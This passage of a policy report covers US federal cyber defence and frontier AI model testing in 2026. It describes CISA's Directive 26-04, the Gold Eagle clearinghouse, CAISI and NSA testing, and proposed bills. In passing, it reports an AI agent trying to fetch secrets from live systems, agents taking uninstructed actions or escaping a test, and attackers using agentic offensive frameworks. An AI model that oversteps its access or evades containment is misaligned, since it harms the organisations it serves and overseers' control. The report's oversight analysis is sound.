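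When MPs debated the Bill in late November, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident that the AI clause would cover. He replied that he might have to write to her. Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its own AI agents, was more concerned about incidents the clause would miss. One of HelmGuard's agents had tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. Because no harm resulted, any report of such a near miss would be voluntary. The government had said in October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses.

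## United States: how federal systems are defended with AI

CISA, the US cyber agency, can order civilian agencies to fix a flaw by a set date, whereas Britain's Government Cyber Unit can set policy for other ministries but usually has to persuade them to make repairs. On 2 June 2026 President Trump told CISA, which had by then lost about a third of its staff, to use this power to speed up the defence of civilian systems.

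### Who defends which systems

CISA's binding operational directives do not cover national security systems, which serve military and intelligence work, or certain other systems that the defence department and the intelligence agencies run (CISA, *BOD 26-04*, 2026). The defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, protects its own networks. The NSA, the department's signals intelligence agency, has long overseen the security of national security systems across the government.

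The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, writes the security policy that civilian agencies must follow, and CISA puts it into practice through directives. In May 2026, OMB issued new rules on the network activity records agencies must keep, so they can detect and investigate intrusions faster, according to Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts*. The National Cyber Director advises the president on cyber policy and helps coordinate the agencies.

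The head of each agency is responsible for securing its systems and must comply with CISA's directives. If the Agriculture Department leaves a server unpatched, the agriculture secretary answers for it, not CISA. Unlike the British plan in January, the June order did not name one official responsible for the risks that agencies share.

### Six duties and their deadlines

Section 2 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers the defence of computer systems and sets six duties, five of them due within 30 days.

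| Responsible | Duty | Deadline (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems | 2 July |
| Secretary of War | Prioritise the cyber defence of the department's own systems | 2 July |
| Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue binding directives and guidance, expand programmes for AI-enabled defence, and help others get access to the tools | 2 July |
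| Secretary of the Treasury | Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | 2 July |
| OMB | Determine whether existing grants could fund AI tools that detect vulnerabilities | 2 July |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the routes by which cyber specialists join the US Tech Force, a recruitment scheme | 1 August |

For military and national security systems, Trump asked only for "appropriate and expeditious action". He did not specify a product or a test of success, and much of the work is secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether those networks were any safer by 2 July. OMB had only to find out whether suitable money existed. The whole order depends on funds that Congress has already approved.

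CISA's duty was the broadest. It included helping agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get AI tools, including "covered frontier models", models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. CISA can offer them help but cannot order them to accept it or to patch their systems.

### How Directive 26-04 ranks a vulnerability

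CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, eight days after the order. The directive combined and revised two earlier ones, one on internet-facing systems and one on vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting. Agencies must now fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and may leave others until later.

The directive uses four questions to set the deadline for each flaw:

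- Can people reach the affected system from the internet or another public network without logging in?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, its public list of flaws that attackers have used?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack, from finding a target to breaking in?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the software, or only partial control?

Each of the four questions has two possible answers, which gives 16 combinations. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each combination.

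| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in catalogue, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in catalogue, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In catalogue, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
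| In catalogue, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

Suppose an agency runs the same file-sharing software on two servers, one open to the internet and one reachable only from inside its network. A researcher finds a flaw that gives an attacker total control, but each attack needs skilled manual work. The agency has 14 days to fix the public server but can leave the internal one until its next scheduled major upgrade.

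A month later, criminals start using the flaw and CISA adds it to the catalogue. An agency that still has the flaw on a public server must now fix it within three days and check the server for signs of a break-in. The deadline for an internal server becomes 14 days. The check matters because a patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside.

AI could shorten many of these deadlines without any change to the software. If an AI agent becomes able to carry out the manual part of the attack, the answer to the automation question changes, and the deadline for a public server falls from 14 days to three, even if nobody has attacked it yet. CISA therefore has to update its ratings as the models improve.

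Agencies must fix every flaw in the catalogue within 14 days, about a third of the 43 days that organisations typically took, according to Verizon's figures. But even a three-day deadline is much slower than the hours that Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC recommended.

Agencies had 180 days to prepare, so the deadlines apply from 7 December 2026, according to VulnCheck. It is too early to know how many agencies can meet them.

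### Ratings, contractors and penalties

An agency has to work out for itself whether a system is publicly exposed. CISA says it publishes the answers to the other three questions for every vulnerability with a CVE identifier, the standard reference number for publicly known flaws. VulnCheck, which benefits if the government's ratings look incomplete, found answers for only 45.8 per cent of these vulnerabilities, leaving agencies to assess the rest by hand. Both claims could be true if CISA rates new vulnerabilities but has never rated many old ones.

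Gaps in the ratings waste effort, because 20 agencies with the same product may each have to assess the same flaw, and they could reach different conclusions and set different deadlines. Flaws that an AI model finds in an agency's own code are even harder to assess, because they will often have no CVE identifier for the agency to look up.

The directive does not bind contractors directly. CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, made matching rules mandatory for those services by 7 December. This extends the policy to systems that agencies pay for but cannot repair themselves.

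CISA has little power to punish agencies. Its earlier directive on known exploited vulnerabilities required them to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, SecurityWeek reported. The new directive requires agencies to update their policies and give CISA copies on request. This legal duty is stronger than British guidance, but an agency with a 20-year-old system still needs money and engineers to comply.

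### The AI platform that CISA promised

On 3 June Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told a conference in Baltimore that the agency would give federal partners "specific artificial intelligence platform access" before the end of the week. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that he hoped AI would reduce the number of exposed systems and help agencies deal with ageing technology.

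In an interview after the speech, Andersen described the platform as "still in flight", and Federal News Network reported that the platform needed a clearer definition. He wanted it to give information about exposed systems and vulnerabilities to the people who could fix them. He did not name the models or the first users, but he said the discussion so far had mainly concerned one supplier and one AI capability. He probably meant Anthropic and Mythos, since CISA received full access to Mythos Preview that month.

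At least one civilian department had begun to use Mythos by late August. Tony Brannum, the Agriculture Department's chief information security officer, said on 25 August that his staff were "starting to pilot some of the Mythos now", according to MeriTalk. They were paying particular attention to identity management, so that an agent would not get access to everything. It is unclear whether the department got the model through CISA. Brannum gave no results, so the pilot cannot be compared with the British hackathons, which produced figures for findings and cost.

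Agencies may be able to obtain a model without CISA, because Anthropic had opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector teams by December. A shared platform would still help small agencies that have no specialists, and it would let CISA see when several agencies had the same flaw. If every agency arranges its own supplier, CISA has to collect that information afterwards.

### Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse

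AI tools also create duplicated work that no single agency can prevent. If five banks scan the same open-source software, its maintainer may receive five reports of one flaw, and the banks will have paid for four unnecessary scans. The clearinghouse is meant to reduce this duplication by coordinating scans, checking results and deciding which repairs come first.

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as already operating by the time of the announcement, so the Treasury may have formed it on time. The White House claimed that Gold Eagle could use existing powers and resources to receive and patch vulnerabilities at a speed and scale "never seen before".

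CISA described the project more narrowly in August, when it and the Treasury released its software. Gold Eagle takes in vulnerability reports, helps validate them and removes duplicates. If a report qualifies for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder gives the software's maker time to prepare a fix, Gold Eagle opens a case in VINCE, CISA's existing platform for this work. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* says the system supplements what companies already do.

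The clearinghouse should help with triage, but it leaves most repairs to the same people as before. CNN's Hadas Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, quotes a White House official as saying that a team of industry and government engineers was working to "triage, prioritize and fix" vulnerabilities. That team could be a real help to unpaid maintainers if it writes good patches. However, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes the clearinghouse as mainly a coordinating body that cannot make companies fix their flaws.

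### Who takes part, and why the Treasury leads

The White House declined to name the companies in Gold Eagle and described them only as open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* names one participant, WaterISAC itself, which shares security information among American water utilities. WaterISAC planned to tell its members what it learned, and they could also apply to join Gold Eagle directly. SC Media reported that Anthropic was expected to take part.

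Accounts differ on who manages the project. In July, CyberScoop reported that the Treasury would manage it with contributions from CISA and the defence department, while SC Media wrote that the administration had not said who would oversee daily operations. By September, Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) listed both the Treasury and CISA as managers. CISA runs VINCE, so it presumably does much of the technical work whichever department is formally in charge.

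Trump's order gives no reason for choosing the Treasury, but testimony by the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggests a likely one. He told senators on 3 June that he was in contact with all the large AI laboratories and had brought their executives together with the heads of the country's largest banks, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Banks have money and experienced security teams, and a single flaw in software they share could disrupt payments across the country. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* also reports signs of an early focus on financial institutions.

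These are good reasons to involve the Treasury, but weaker reasons to put it in charge of flaws in water and hospital systems. CISA already works with those sectors and has the platform for handling disclosures. The Treasury also has security problems of its own. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reports that the heads of four financial regulators had to defend their cyber practices before a House committee on 1 December, after a breach of a Treasury system. The breach could make companies more reluctant to send the Treasury details of their unfixed flaws, although it is not evidence that Gold Eagle is insecure.

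Companies can refuse to take part. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk, and complained that an earlier draft had been stronger. Bessent replied that the only change was to shorten the deadline from 90 days to 30, and that the order balanced innovation and safety well.

GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* points out that a voluntary system needs companies to trust it. That trust depends partly on a 2015 law on cybersecurity information sharing, which protects companies that give threat information to the government. National Law Review warned that the law's core protections were authorised only until 30 September 2026. If they lapse, a company's lawyers may advise it not to report a flaw.

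Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts also thought the government's promises were overblown, although they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that the government and most private organisations still lack basic processes for handling vulnerabilities. Luta has a commercial interest in this view because it advises clients on such processes, but the queue of unpatched open-source flaws supports the argument.

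### More duties and fewer people

Federal News Network counted five initiatives that the June order gave CISA a role in leading. The agency also had to design a new technical architecture for OMB's rules on network records. Meanwhile, its staff had fallen from roughly 3,400 to 2,200 under the Trump administration. In May, MeriTalk had reported that CISA had lost about 1,000 people since January 2025 and that the administration had proposed cutting the agency's budget by hundreds of millions of dollars.

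Republicans defended the reductions as a way to return CISA to its main job of defending networks after it became involved in countering election misinformation in 2020, according to TechTarget's *News brief* from October 2025. Trump's order is consistent with that argument, since every duty it gave CISA concerns cyber defence or the testing of AI models.

The argument is a reason to end the misinformation work, but it does not show how many people CISA needs to rate vulnerabilities, help agencies repair systems or respond to intrusions. Directive 26-04 gives some support to the case for a leaner approach, because agencies can stop rushing to fix minor flaws. But this mostly reduces the agencies' work, since CISA still has to rate the flaws and check what the agencies do.

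Politicians from both parties criticised the cuts. Don Bacon, the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee on cyber and military technology, said in May that the administration had weakened CISA because it did not realise how much the agency contributed to defence. The Democrat James Walkinshaw was most worried about state and local governments and small infrastructure operators, which often cannot afford to defend themselves. CISA can only offer these organisations help, so a staff shortage may affect them more than it affects a federal department with its own security team.

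In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House committee that CISA needed 2,800 employees, which would reverse half of the agency's staffing decline from 3,400. His estimate is stronger evidence of a shortage than complaints from opponents of the cuts, because he was responsible for the agency and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems. Recruits would also need time to learn the work, and the order's first deadlines were only a month away.

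Andersen had argued for new methods in May, warning that the government was "just not going to be able to keep up using traditional mechanisms" with the number of vulnerabilities that AI would find. Automation might let a smaller agency do more, but CISA needed people to build and supervise the automated systems.

### Attacks with AI agents

On 30 November CISA warned that attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, toolkits that use language models to automate stages of a cyber attack. It named five, including ARTEX and PentAGI. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" in federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. MeriTalk noted that CISA did not say how many incidents there were or which federal agencies were involved. The alert therefore shows that federal systems were attacked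 this way, but not how often the attackers succeeded or how much damage they did.

The frameworks let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but CISA wrote that they do not change attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. This is a good argument for Directive 26-04, which the alert refers readers to, because a patch works equally well against a person and an AI agent.

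Patching helps less once an attacker is inside. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, MeriTalk reported. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive within seconds, but deciding to take a live system offline may still take an hour. Both claims come from security companies, but CISA addressed the same delay when it advised organisations to decide beforehand who has the authority to contain an attack, and to practise doing it.

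Roth's main recommendation was to remove services and features that people do not need. CISA also advised limiting the number of systems on the internet, which can give agencies a longer deadline under the directive. In the example of the file-sharing software, taking the public server off the internet before the criminals attacked would have changed its deadline from 14 days to the next major upgrade. An understaffed agency might find that easier than an emergency patch.

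Agencies were also preparing to leave some decisions to machines eventually. Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, announced on 14 October that the council of federal security chiefs had set up a working group on AI security governance. According to MeriTalk, the group would write rules to help officials make faster decisions with AI now and move slowly towards "machine-to-machine" defence. The council was also planning its second government-wide exercise for security chiefs and trying to replace outdated edge devices, which connect an agency's network to the outside. Replacing those devices is probably more urgent, because attackers can reach them directly.

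### The House bills of November 2026

In November House Republicans introduced four bills that would give CISA new duties or people, as ExecutiveGov reported.

- The AI INSIGHT Act deals with AI agents on federal civilian systems. With CISA's help, agencies would identify the agents on their networks, limit each one to the access it needs, monitor it and shut it off if necessary.
- The BRIDGE AI Act would create a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from national laboratories, universities and companies.
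- The SECURE IT Act would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's existing role as the lead agency for the security of the IT sector, which it would exercise through CISA.
- The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA.

The board would investigate major incidents, including attacks linked to AI, establish their causes and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. It would need a majority vote to open a case and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases. It could not regulate anyone, and its findings could not create civil or criminal liability. Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, also backed it.

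Protection from liability should encourage engineers to explain their mistakes, but a company or agency could ignore the board's recommendations without penalty. The board would also sit inside CISA, which helps agencies respond to attacks, so it would sometimes have to judge the work of the organisation that houses it. An outside board would be more independent, but it would have to hire technical staff or borrow them, probably from CISA.

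## United States: who tests frontier models

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the director of the NSA the job of deciding which AI models count as "covered frontier models", which CISA is supposed to help agencies and hospitals get. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tested frontier models, so from June a company preparing a launch had to deal with both the NSA and CAISI.

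### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It put the institute inside NIST, which develops standards and measurement methods but does not license products, so companies could show the institute unreleased models without going to a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do so. The institute announced their testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*.

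The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. CAISI continued the testing. It renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

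CAISI was renamed again in the autumn, after Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

### What the agreements allow

CAISI can test the five companies' models before and after public release and do research with the developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* outlines how this works.

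Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to write an attack, the tester learns little about whether it could write one. Safeguards may also fail, because users find ways round them and a thief could remove them. CAISI may therefore be handling a more dangerous model than the one later sold, and has to guard it accordingly.

Tests can also take place in classified settings. On a classified network, an evaluator can use details that she couldn't type into a company's ordinary website. For example, she could test whether a model can repeat an attack that a foreign intelligence service has used and the US has never made public.

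Evaluators from elsewhere in government can join CAISI's tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of specialists that CAISI convenes from several agencies. When NIST announced the taskforce in November 2024, it listed members from the Defence Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce could therefore give the people who defend government networks an early view of what a new model can do, though NIST did not say in its May announcement how quickly they see results.

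By 5 May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Testing one model for hacking and then for help with weapons might count as one evaluation or two, so the total can't be compared directly with the British institute's figure of more than 30 models.

NIST's announcement mentions no duty to submit every model, no minimum notice before a launch and no power to delay a launch. As in Britain, the developer decides what to do if CAISI finds a serious weakness.

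### A small office with no law behind it

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. The British institute took five months to build one realistic test network, so CAISI's budget probably limits how many hard tests it can build itself. This makes evaluators from other agencies more valuable to CAISI and increases its dependence on them.

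CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, was in charge when CAISI announced the May agreements. He resigned after about three months, and the government confirmed his departure on 20 July. Since then the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director.

CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Those reports were useful to organisations outside the TRAINS Taskforce, such as a state government choosing a model or a foreign cyber agency without its own access. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company benefits when a respected public body tests its models, especially if that body cannot block a release, but OpenAI's request also suggests it found the testing useful.

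Congress has not passed a law establishing CAISI, so the administration can easily rename it, change its duties or move its staff. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the office in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). None of the AI bills the committee cleared over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte said Congress could combine the parts of his AI package into one bill in time for a vote in December.

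### Section 3 of the June order

Section 3 of Trump's order does not mention CAISI. It gave the Treasury, the defence department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills and a voluntary framework for companies. The order divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
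| Build the benchmark and design the framework | Treasury, NSA (for the Secretary of War) and CISA (for the Secretary of Homeland Security) | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST (for the Secretary of Commerce) |
| Set the threshold for a covered frontier model | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other defence officials |
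| Decide whether a particular model passes it | The federal government, with no agency named | Nobody named |
| Choose the partners who get early access | The developer and the federal government | Nobody named |

NIST therefore advises on building the test, but the order does not list it among those the NSA director must consult about the pass mark. Four weeks earlier, NIST had announced that CAISI was the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. The administration may have chosen the NSA because the agency knows how the most capable foreign attackers work and already handles such information in secret. That is a good reason to let the NSA write the hardest tasks, but a weaker one for leaving the government's measurement specialists out of deciding what a score means.

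The order also does not name the official who tells a company that its new model has crossed the threshold. It says that the NSA director makes "such a determination", but grammatically this refers to the threshold itself. The gap matters because models often score differently depending on the tools and the number of attempts they get, so somebody has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

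Participating companies can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Press reports often describe this as 30 days before release, which suggests a public launch. The difference matters for the most capable cyber models, because their developers have tended to give selected companies access long before releasing them to the public.

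The last part of section 3 says that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or any requirement for government permission before a release. Officials therefore cannot use it to make the voluntary system compulsory. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and the government keeps its other powers, including the export controls that interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June.

### One model, two routes

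Suppose a company finishes a strong new model at the start of January 2027. It wants to give the model to 40 security firms and utilities on 15 February and sell it to everyone from 1 April.

Under its agreement with CAISI, the company sends a version of the model without safeguards in the second week of January. CAISI's staff test how well it finds software flaws and breaks into simulated networks, and whether it could help someone make a weapon. Specialists from other agencies join some of the tests. CAISI tells the company that users can bypass one safeguard too easily, and the company fixes the safeguard in March. CAISI may test the model again after it goes on sale.

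The company also asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model. The government runs the classified benchmark, and the model passes the NSA's threshold. The company then gives the government access on 16 January, the earliest date the 30 days allow. During that month, company and government officials review the list of 40 partners and might replace a few security firms with rural utilities. The partners get the model 45 days before the public launch.

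For much of January and February, both routes involve the same work. Government testers want a version of the model with few or no safeguards, want to know how well it can attack a network, and may need a classified room for the tests. If CAISI and the NSA work separately, the company's engineers have to support two sets of tests, and the model could be stolen from two places. The results may also differ. CAISI might give the model better tools and find it very dangerous, while the NSA scores it just below the threshold on its own benchmark. Only the NSA's result would make it a covered model, and neither result could stop the launch.

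The two routes differ most on risks other than hacking. The June order's benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at biology would not be a covered model. Of the two routes, only CAISI's agreement might then let the government examine it. In September Anthropic said it had shut down several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

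Much of the duplication would disappear if NSA staff ran their benchmark during CAISI's tests. The May agreements allow this, since they cover classified settings and evaluators from other agencies. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that CAISI has some role in the new framework, but without the text outsiders can't tell whether the government merged the two routes or left companies to go through both.

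### A framework that nobody published

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also kept the framework private, although it is unclassified.

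On 10 September it was still unpublished, and the White House had not answered CBS News's repeated requests for comment. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". At least one company therefore used the system within about a month, but his remark does not show what the government found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

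### Should the threshold be secret?

The White House gave little public explanation for its secrecy, but there are good reasons to classify the benchmark itself. A realistic cyber test contains working attacks, so publishing a task that involves breaking into a type of router that federal agencies use would show criminals how to do it. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and its score would then be a poor measure of its skill against an unfamiliar network. A company that knew the exact threshold might adjust a model to score just below it.

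The drawback is that outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible. If the NSA set it too high, a model that is dangerous to hospitals might not count as covered. If the threshold were too low, the government would help choose the early users of almost every new model. A company that suspected a rival of getting gentler treatment could not prove it, and the government could not easily disprove it.

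Mistakes in secret tests may also go uncorrected for longer. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether the agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. A cyber test with this flaw might record that a model reached its target but miss that it had also attacked a computer outside the exercise. Independent researchers could find such a flaw in a public benchmark, but only people with security clearances can look for it in the NSA's.

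Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which wrote to the White House asking for the framework, argued that the public had a right to know how the government was interpreting the law. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice said that such important decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which deals with the June order, warns more generally against accepting high-stakes AI outputs solely on trust in institutions.

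The arguments for secrecy are stronger for the individual tasks than for the framework. Britain's AISI has published the number of steps in its simulated attacks, the models' success rates and the flaws in its own tests, without giving attackers instructions. The US government could likewise name the companies that take part, describe the kinds of attack it measures and announce when a model crosses the threshold. Such an announcement might show thieves which model to steal, but companies already advertise their strongest models. NIST also has a way to stop developers from training on the questions. In July it launched a programme that tests models on data it withholds, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

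Publishing the exact threshold is harder to justify, because it would help a company that wanted to stay just below it. Members of Congress or independent specialists with clearances could review it instead. The order already allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but lets officials decide when that is.

### The NSA asks for every model

In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but he did not say which companies had joined the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

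This goes further than the June order, which offers early access only to covered frontier models. One practical argument for it is that an agency cannot know a model is below the threshold until somebody has tested it. A new version of a modest model can also be much better at hacking than the last one. But a quick test to see whether a model is covered requires less access than a month of use, and it is unclear whether "all" means a quick test of every model or a month of access to every model.

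Companies may also ask what else the NSA would do with their models. The agency breaks into foreign networks, reportedly with help from Mythos, so testing a new model might help it learn how to use that model in its own attacks. The order requires early access to come with suitable limits on use and disclosure. Those limits could settle the question, but they would presumably be in the framework, which the White House has not published.

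### How CAISI and the NSA divide the work

As of early December 2026, CAISI and the NSA had no known published agreement on who tests what. The order and later announcements suggest a rough division in which CAISI holds the agreements with companies, looks at a wider set of national security risks and writes guidance, while the NSA sets the cyber threshold and has a leading role in the classified tests.

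A joint document of 16 October shows that the agencies' responsibilities are still not clearly divided. In it, CAISI, CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center set out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take serious uninstructed actions during training or testing, as OpenAI's did in July. For example, the agencies recommend that companies limit an agent's network access to a short list of approved destinations, and confirm that shutdown controls work before restarting the agent.

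After an incident, a company must meet any legal duty to report it to CISA. NIST, the NSA and CISA also ask it to send AI-specific details to both CAISI and the NSA's centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company whose agent escaped from a test could therefore be writing to three agencies in the same week, while its engineers were still looking for copies of the agent. The agencies could avoid this by agreeing on one form and one address. They have already written joint guidance, so they can presumably share test results too.

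The White House has become more involved in running CAISI. CNA, citing a 12 October report by The Information, wrote that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISI. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

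PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, but they describe much the same change. The NSA director must also consult Cairncross, among others, about the threshold, so Cairncross could bring CAISI's findings into that decision even though the order gives NIST no role in it. His office also reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until US agencies had tested them.

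Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the office more attention and money. The story gives no example of an altered finding, but since CAISI has stopped publishing its reports, outsiders would have little chance of spotting one.

### The Super Intelligence Force

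On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its vice chairs, none of whom comes from NIST or the Commerce Department, are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

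The task force has 120 days to report to the president, so the deadline would be 1 February 2027 if the count began on the day of the announcement. The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The report could therefore change the division of work between CAISI and the NSA only months after the June order created it.

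Toh saw the appointments as part of an effort to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Clayton's role overseeing the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, supports this reading. The choice of the trade commission's chairman as a vice chair counts against it, because consumer protection is one of his agency's main jobs. The report will be better evidence than the membership list.

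Clayton has focused more on incidents than on testing. He told an interviewer on 17 October that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force was considering whether to require AI companies to report incidents. Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Under a reporting requirement, the government would learn of such failures after they happened, but testers would gain no right to see the model beforehand.

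At its first meeting the task force set up committees on reporting and response, on critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability, as Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports. The president's council of science advisers is to study AI risks separately. The account of the meeting mentions no committee on testing models before release.

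### A bill to make the tests compulsory

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November that would replace the voluntary system for the most powerful models. Under their American AI Security Act, a developer would have to give the NSA access to such a model before releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially changed version. The developer would also have to hand over information about the model's training and the developer's own safety tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the main terms.

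The NSA would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review by another 30. It would check whether the model could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber attacks, which would close the gap in the June order's benchmark. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

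That exception protects companies if the agency never finishes a review, but it makes staffing important. If six companies submitted models in the same month and the NSA had enough specialists for four reviews, two models could reach the public before their reviews were finished. The NSA could bring in CAISI's testers to help, but the bill assigns the reviews to the NSA. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the NSA and the defence department.

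Gottheimer argued that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a reasonable case for using a public body, and it would apply to CAISI as well as the NSA, since CAISI already tests models in classified settings. By 17 November the bill was with the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence.

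## Australia: the Medicare portal breach and the bodies that had to respond

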